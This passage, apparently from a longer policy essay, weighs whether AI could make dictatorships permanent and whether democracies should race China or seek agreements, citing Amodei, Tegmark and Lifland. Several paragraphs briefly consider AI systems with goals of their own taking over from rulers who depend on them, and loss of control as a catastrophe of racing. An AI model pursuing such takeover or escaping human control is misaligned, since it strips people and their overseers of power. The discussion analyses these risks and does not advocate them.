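More AI could do some of this checking. For every flagged message, a second model could read 40,000 tokens of background on the sender, roughly the length of a short book, for a total, again, of 2.8 trillion tokens. Suppose that one message in a million really concerns a plot against the government, that each check catches 90 per cent of the plots that reach it, and that the second and third checks each clear 99 per cent of the remaining false alarms.

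| After | False alarms a day | Real plots flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 70 million | 63,000 | 0.09% |
| Second check | 700,000 | 56,700 | 7% |
| Third check | 7,000 | 51,000 | 88% |

These numbers are favourable to the police because they hold only if the models make unrelated mistakes. A joke that fools the first model may well fool the second. The third check also leaves about 19,000 plots a day undetected.

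*The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, calls the choice between missing real threats and accusing loyal people "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". It argues that better engineering won't remove the problem, because real threats are rare, people adapt to surveillance and officials manipulate the figures their superiors judge them by. That seems right, but a government doesn't need perfect accuracy. The police who detained people because Xinjiang's platform flagged them were willing to accept a great many mistakes, and better models would reduce both kinds of error.

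### Would the ruler know what was going on?

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has argued that AI could turn dictatorships' concentration of information, long a handicap, into their "decisive advantage in the 21st century". In his reply, *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Crooked Timber, 2023), the political scientist Henry Farrell says he thinks this is nonsense. He argues that officials whose careers depend on a number will falsify it, and that an AI trained on false numbers will give false answers.

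*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that democracies learn about their mistakes from voters, journalists and opponents, while authoritarian rulers silence those people and have to rely on reports from subordinates who are afraid of them. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an online system for reporting new diseases. But when Covid appeared in Wuhan, local officials bypassed the system, punished a doctor who had raised the alarm and kept announcing that there were no new cases until important political meetings were over.

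AI can make such mistakes harder to notice. Suppose the police train a model on past arrests, and most of the people arrested came from one minority. Officers who follow the model's predictions will watch that minority more closely and arrest more of its members, and the new arrests will seem to confirm that the model was right. This happens in democracies too, but victims there can complain publicly or go to court.

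Censorship creates a related problem, because frightened people stop writing what they think. Yang, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, calls this the "authoritarian data problem" and tests it with an AI experiment and data on Chinese censorship. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes* (2023), AI became less accurate at censoring where there had already been more censorship and repression. It did even worse in a crisis, when people suddenly revealed their real views, and adding more data did not easily fix the problem. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds that people keep inventing puns and euphemisms, so what the software has learned is soon out of date.

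But Yang also found that an AI censor becomes more accurate when it is trained on writing from free countries, where people discuss forbidden subjects openly. Yang and Roberts likewise warn in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that data from democracies is valuable to repressive AI elsewhere. Today's large language models learn from text from all over the world and are much better at recognising a new pun than the systems of a few years ago. So this part of the objection is probably getting weaker.

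AI could also help a ruler get round dishonest officials by using measurements they don't control. The economist Luis Martínez compared countries' reported growth with the brightness of their lights at night in satellite images, and estimated in 2022 that autocracies exaggerate their annual growth by about 35 per cent. A ruler with good AI could make many such checks every day, although it would be harder to measure how many people secretly want him gone.

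A dictator also has to want the truth. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine*, a working paper from the University of Chicago, models a dictator who has more to lose if he loses power because he has repressed his opponents. He therefore chooses loyal subordinates over competent ones, which makes bad decisions more likely. A smarter model doesn't help a ruler who punishes its developers whenever it contradicts him, so improvements in AI may do little to weaken this version of the objection.

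Still, bad decisions don't necessarily end a dictatorship. Mao launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958, and it led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people, but he remained in power until he died in 1976. Better information might help dictators last longer, but a badly informed dictator with an obedient army can also stay in power for a long time, and may do more harm.

### Can the ruler keep AI on his side?

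A dictatorship that wants AI for its economy also has to stop it from spreading forbidden ideas, but this censorship seems unlikely to slow the economy much. The Chinese models that Pan and Xu tested on political questions made more mistakes than foreign ones, so making a model obedient seems to reduce its accuracy somewhat. But a model can avoid discussing the Tiananmen Square massacre and still be very good at designing chips. The state could also keep an uncensored model for its own analysts and give the public a restricted one, although this would bring back a smaller version of Caplan's dilemma, because the analysts would learn what everyone else was forbidden to know.

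Ordinary people could use AI as well. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships*, the political scientist Rory Truex notes that some people think chatbots are hard to censor and will therefore undermine dictatorships, and he mentions a *Wall Street Journal* editorial called "AI Is Bound to Subvert Communism". An open-weight model on a laptop can translate foreign news, disguise a writer's style and explain how to get around a firewall, all without sending anything over the internet.

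If small models keep catching up with large ones, citizens will have powerful tools to help them learn and hide. The police will have the same tools and much more computing power, because the state can buy far more chips. People also have to contact each other to organise a protest, and the state can watch the network and arrest whoever it likes. The advantage seems likely to stay with the government unless its own officials start using these models to work against it.

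A dictator who relies on AI could lose control of it himself, and this objection to the idea of a permanent dictatorship grows stronger as AI improves. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it and can't easily use humans to keep it in check. If the AI had goals of its own, those people would have made it much easier for the AI to take over. A dictator who had replaced his soldiers, censors and officials with AI would be in the same position permanently. Kulveit and colleagues likewise expect that gradual dependence on AI could eventually leave even the elite with little control.

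A cautious dictator might therefore keep some human soldiers and officials, despite some risk of a coup. Keeping them could protect his subjects a little. If he miscalculated and lost control of the AI, his rule would end, but his subjects would be very unlikely to gain their freedom.

### Long-lived or permanent?

AI could make dictatorships last much longer without making any of them permanent. Suppose a regime has the same chance of falling every year.

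| Chance of falling each year | Average lifetime | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | 0.6% | Almost none |
| 1% | 100 years | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 99% | 90% |

If surveillance cut a dictatorship's annual risk of falling from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the result would be terrible for several generations, but the regime would still almost certainly fall within a few centuries. To last for thousands of years, it would have to be almost immune to coups, wars, succession disputes and technical failures. The case for permanent lock-in therefore relies much more on AGI that can replace both the ruler and the people he depends on than on better versions of today's surveillance and censorship.

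Few people have estimated how likely this is. In a passage he posted on Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5 per cent probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He admits this involves guesswork, and the estimate long predates today's AI. In the chapter, he lowers it to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raises it to 25 per cent if only one country is left.

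## Does the danger of AI repression favour racing or agreement?

A lead in AI over a dictatorship does little to protect the dictatorship's own people, because the police can watch and censor them with models well behind the frontier. The lead matters much more to countries the dictatorship might want to conquer or coerce. Dario Amodei, who has made probably the most developed case for keeping democracies ahead, cites both repression and the threat to other countries.

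### Amodei's case for keeping a lead

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, Amodei wrote that he saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy. He therefore proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, build powerful AI quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its rivals. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, and would share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. Amodei hoped its rivals would eventually accept these terms, leading to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the West's dominance after the Soviet collapse.

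The coalition might not need a long lead. In January 2025, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that AI can help build better AI, so a temporary advantage might become durable.

A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei described how an autocracy might use powerful AI to run swarms of armed drones, watch its whole population, tailor propaganda to each person and plan its strategy. He worried most about the Chinese Communist Party, though he granted that the Chinese people were the most likely victims. He also wanted democracies to rule out mass surveillance and mass propaganda against their own citizens.

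By September 2026, Amodei no longer wanted to build quickly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger of losing control of AI, but that democracies could slow down only as far as their lead allowed. He therefore wanted that lead to be "as large as possible" (quoted in TechRadar, *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*) and asked Washington for stricter controls on chips. On this version of the argument, democracies need a lead so that they have time for safety work.

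Amodei doesn't reject agreements with China. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, his September essay set out four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, which he thought unlikely. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first. His company, Anthropic, had argued in May for a lead of 12 to 24 months, which it thought would also help safety talks with Chinese experts.

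A larger lead might make American officials more willing to talk, but the methods used to gain it could make Chinese officials less willing. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry dismissed the September essay as a Cold War script. China could also retaliate. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* notes that China can restrict rare earths, which American weapons need, and that American data centres depend on many Chinese components.

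### Repression at home and domination abroad

A state needs few chips to read all its citizens' messages. China's might come to about 2.8 trillion tokens a day. A small model that uses 3 billion parameters per token needs about 6 billion operations to process each one, so fewer than 500 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed could process them all. A model ten times larger would need about 5,000. Smugglers alone have probably brought at least 100,000 H100s into China, so no plausible export control would leave the police without enough chips.

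More advanced repression, such as an army of machines that never refuses an order, probably needs AI more capable than today's best systems, but an American lead by itself would only delay such repression in China.

Racing might even bring that technology to China sooner. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are six or seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if their developers couldn't follow the Americans. The estimate builds on a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the leading American laboratories' 16-fold advantage in compute should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts that lead by about half. ChinaTalk adds that followers also save money by waiting, since specialised training data becomes much cheaper after a few months. The evidence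 on distillation is scarce, so the figures could easily be wrong. But if they are roughly right, each American advance helps China make its own.

The case for a lead is stronger when the danger is an attack on another country. A government that is several months ahead can use its models to find and fix weaknesses in its networks before a rival's models can exploit them. It might also deter an invasion by developing better weapons. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that democracies need enough capability to defend themselves. But he doubts that a slightly better model would let China dominate them, because wars also depend on factories, energy, alliances and logistics. His objection is weaker if an intelligence explosion makes a small lead enormous. But he asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control its AI in that case.

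### Would winning help?

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, answered Amodei's first essay the same month in *The Hopium Wars: the AGI Entente Delusion* (2024). He argued that companies were much closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. If so, the first country to build AGI would also be the first to lose control of it, and racing to build it would lead the entente to its own destruction.

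Tegmark thinks the United States and China should each ban uncontrollable AGI at home, because neither government wants to lose power to a machine. Neither ban would depend on a treaty. Both countries could keep developing "tool AI", meaning systems that people can control, and would later share an interest in stopping everyone else from building AGI. This corresponds to the case in Roussel and colleagues' model where losing control is so bad that each state pauses even if the other races.

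Governments will behave this way only if they share Tegmark's fear, and Trump clearly doesn't. Tegmark's proposal would also allow much of today's repression to continue, since facial recognition and censorship software are tool AI. It could prevent more extreme repression if that requires AGI.

Amodei and Tegmark disagree most about how long it will take to make powerful AI safe. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that very low risk would require many years of slower development. If he is right, a seven-month lead is far too short even if democracies use all of it for safety, so they would need China's cooperation. If another year would be enough, Amodei's plan is much more likely to work.

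Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject both the self-interested and the moral case for racing, largely because a race could lead to several catastrophes, including an AI takeover, a preventive war, and the winner using perfectly functioning AI to dominate everyone. Disproving one danger would leave the others, and five independent dangers with a 3 per cent chance each would mean a 14 per cent chance of at least one. They accept that racing might be warranted against a rival that was certain to race, but they think China isn't certain to race and that American policy can influence whether it does.

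The case for racing also depends on how bad foreign domination would be compared with losing control of AI. Suppose racing would cut the chance of domination from 10 per cent to 4 per cent but raise the chance of losing control from 5 per cent to 10 per cent. If the two outcomes are equally bad, racing is slightly better, because it removes six points of risk and adds five. If domination is only half as bad, the six points count as three, and racing is a mistake. The numbers are invented, but the calculation counts only what racing changes, so repression inside China adds to the case for racing only to the extent that racing would prevent or delay it.

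### What would help people living under repression?

Policies that protect other countries from a dictatorship often do little for its own population.

| Policy | Effect on repression at home | Effect on domination abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on AI chips | Small for current methods, perhaps a delay for future ones | Potentially large while the rival can't make enough good chips |
| Controls on surveillance equipment | Some effect on countries that import it, little on China | Little |
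| Limits on access to frontier models | Little while good open models are available | Some, because copying becomes harder |
| Tools for getting round censorship | Some, for people who want to use them | Little |
| A cap on AI development | None on present methods, potentially large on future ones | Potentially large, if both sides comply |

Chip controls get the most attention. Tarun Chhabra, who works on national security policy at Anthropic, told the US Senate in December 2025 that access to advanced chips and chip-making tools was the most important controllable factor in whether China could catch up. Chhabra (2025) also said that Anthropic was the only frontier company to deny its models to any firm with majority owners based in China, wherever the firm operated. Denying them models may hinder Chinese developers, but a police force can download an open Chinese model instead.

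Controls on surveillance equipment target repression more directly. In October 2019 the United States restricted exports to several Chinese surveillance companies, including Hikvision, SenseTime and Megvii, because of their role in repression in Xinjiang. The companies had other suppliers and a large home market, and SenseTime went public in Hong Kong two years later. Such controls could do more in a country like Pakistan, which has bought surveillance systems from both Western and Chinese companies, but only if Chinese suppliers don't replace the Western ones.

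Democracies can also help people get round censorship. The United States has long funded tools such as the anonymity network Tor and the VPN service Psiphon. When Chen and Yang offered Beijing students free access, nearly half never used it, so free access alone may not achieve much. These tools also stop working when a government cuts off the internet, as Iran's did in January 2026. But a democracy could improve the tools without building more powerful AI.

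### Would an agreement legitimise repression?

One objection to an AI agreement is that it would give a repressive government respectability without restraining its police. Critics said much the same about the Helsinki Accords of 1975, in which Western governments accepted Europe's borders and the Soviet bloc promised to respect human rights. The Soviet Union didn't keep that promise, but dissidents in Moscow set up a group in 1976 to record violations, and Czechoslovak dissidents cited the accords in their Charter 77 manifesto the next year. The accords didn't stop the authorities from imprisoning many of these people, but they did give the dissidents official promises to quote.

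Making cooperation depend on human rights can fail too. In 1974 the US Congress tied normal trade with the Soviet Union to free emigration. The Soviet government rejected the terms, and Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to 13,000 in 1975. The decline had begun before the law passed, so the law can't explain all of it.

A better version of the objection is that governments may keep quiet about abuses to protect an agreement. The American and British governments muted their protests about Soviet germ weapons because they didn't want to weaken Gorbachev. A president who needed Chinese inspectors to keep visiting data centres might say less about Xinjiang.

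That would be a drawback, but racing wouldn't free anyone in Xinjiang either. A cap that held could keep Chinese leaders from obtaining AI that could replace soldiers and officials, whereas an American lead would probably only delay them. Anyone mainly concerned about a permanent dictatorship in China therefore has more reason to want a reliable cap than a lead of several months.

### Would monitoring AI create new tools of control?

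A worldwide system strong enough to prevent dangerous AI might become dangerous itself. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom imagines an extreme case in which everyone wears a device that constantly records them, so that the authorities can stop anyone building a catastrophic weapon. He did not recommend this, but a future government might use the same reasoning to justify similar surveillance.

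MIRI's draft treaty would be much less intrusive at first. Inspectors would track clusters of AI chips and would have no reason to read anyone's messages. But the draft also restricts some AI research, which would give a government an excuse to investigate scientists it disliked. And if training methods kept improving, inspectors might eventually have to monitor ordinary people's gaming computers. The MIRI researchers concede that the treaty would create some new opportunities for authoritarian abuse, though they think the present course creates more.

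The danger depends on how strict the limit is and how long it lasts. A register of large data centres would add little to what governments already know about industry. Decades of searching for small computers and forbidden ideas would be much worse, particularly if one organisation could also switch off the world's chips.

A race would also bring surveillance. The United States would probably have to vet AI researchers, restrict their travel and monitor their communications to keep Chinese spies from stealing frontier models. It might also give its intelligence agencies better AI than any that outsiders could examine.

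### Could the winner's government misuse AI?

The case for a democratic lead depends on the leading country staying democratic and restraining its own government. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* notes that Amodei's June 2026 policy essay treats the state as both a legitimate protector and a potential source of AI-powered tyranny. His company had already clashed with the American government over surveillance.

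In February 2026 the US defence department demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Officials replied that they had no interest in illegal mass surveillance and that a supplier shouldn't decide how the armed forces use a lawful product. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the law had not caught up with AI, because government agencies could already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and contacts without a warrant, and AI could combine these into a profile of almost anyone.

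In March the department blacklisted Anthropic, calling it a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked some of the government's measures that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related measure. OpenAI signed its own deal with the department and, after criticism, added wording against domestic surveillance.

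The dispute shows that a company's refusal offers limited protection, because the government can punish the company and turn to a competitor. It doesn't show that the department was planning mass surveillance of Americans. Still, Anthropic could argue its case in public and win a court order against the government. A Chinese company that openly refused to help the security services would be far less likely to manage either.

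Those democratic checks have been slow to stop American surveillance before. From 2006 a secret court let the National Security Agency collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The public learned about it only in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor, illegally leaked classified documents. A government oversight board found no terrorism investigation in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome, and Congress ended it in 2015.

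Those checks would be less reliable if the government had AI that could replace soldiers and officials. Caplan's worry about a world with only one country left also applies to an American victory. A dominant United States might leave other countries independent, but if its own democracy failed, they would have little power to resist it.

### What each policy assumes about the rival

Each of these policies depends on a different guess about China: a complete ban, a promise to stop if others do, a race, and using a lead to work on safety.

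| Policy | What it assumes | What happens if the assumption is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A ban by one country | China will slow down greatly without a leader to follow, or will agree to stop too | China eventually builds more powerful AI alone |
| A pledge to stop if others do | China prefers joint restraint, and each side can check the other | The pledge never takes effect, or one side cheats |
| A race | China will race whatever the United States does | The United States helps start a race it could have avoided |
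| A lead spent on safety | China won't catch up before the safety work is done | The United States has to speed up again or fall behind |

Governments have tried restraint without a treaty before. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Americans kept testing, and he resumed in February 1987. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev responded within days with similar cuts. By then the Cold War was nearly over and both men wanted to get rid of weapons that might be lost or stolen, so each had reasons to make cuts even if the other didn't. Neither side had inspectors to check the cuts, and American officials later accused Russia of not carrying out all of its promises.

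If the United States were seven months ahead and slowed to half its old speed, the amount of safety work it could do before losing its lead would depend on the follower's speed.

| China's speed, relative to the old American speed | Time until China catches up | Extra time for American safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 14 months | 7 months |
| Three-quarters | 28 months | 14 months |
| Three-fifths | 70 months | 35 months |
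| Half | Never | No limit |

In the first row, the United States takes 14 months to make seven months' worth of progress, so it gains seven months. Slowing down more gently wouldn't help, because if China stays at full speed the extra time always equals the original lead. The United States could turn a seven-month lead into the year or two that Amodei wants only if China also slowed down.

ChinaTalk expects that it would, because Chinese developers would have less to copy, and concludes that the United States could slow down somewhat without losing its lead. It also considers letting laboratories keep building models but delaying their release. This might preserve the lead even better, but it wouldn't slow the development of dangerous AI inside the laboratories.

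Chinese developers could also see an American slowdown as a chance to overtake. Aditya Sinha argues in The New Indian Express that Amodei's plan invites them to try. Drawing on the model by Roussel and colleagues, he says that the country that is behind stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. By his count, the September essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information about accidents with Beijing. Chip controls could still help if they left China too far behind to have a realistic chance of overtaking, but they wouldn't make its leaders more worried about AI.

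Amodei's November proposals would use up only a small part of the American lead. He suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much better model to help develop its successors. Lifland and his colleagues estimate that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, though they stress that their estimates for the waiting period are very uncertain. Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland's group thinks this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continued.

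Lifland would rather pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If that failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, he would resume only as fast as the United States needed to avoid losing. The pause would use up part of the American lead, but it would show American officials how fast Chinese developers advanced without new American models to follow, and therefore how much longer the United States could wait.
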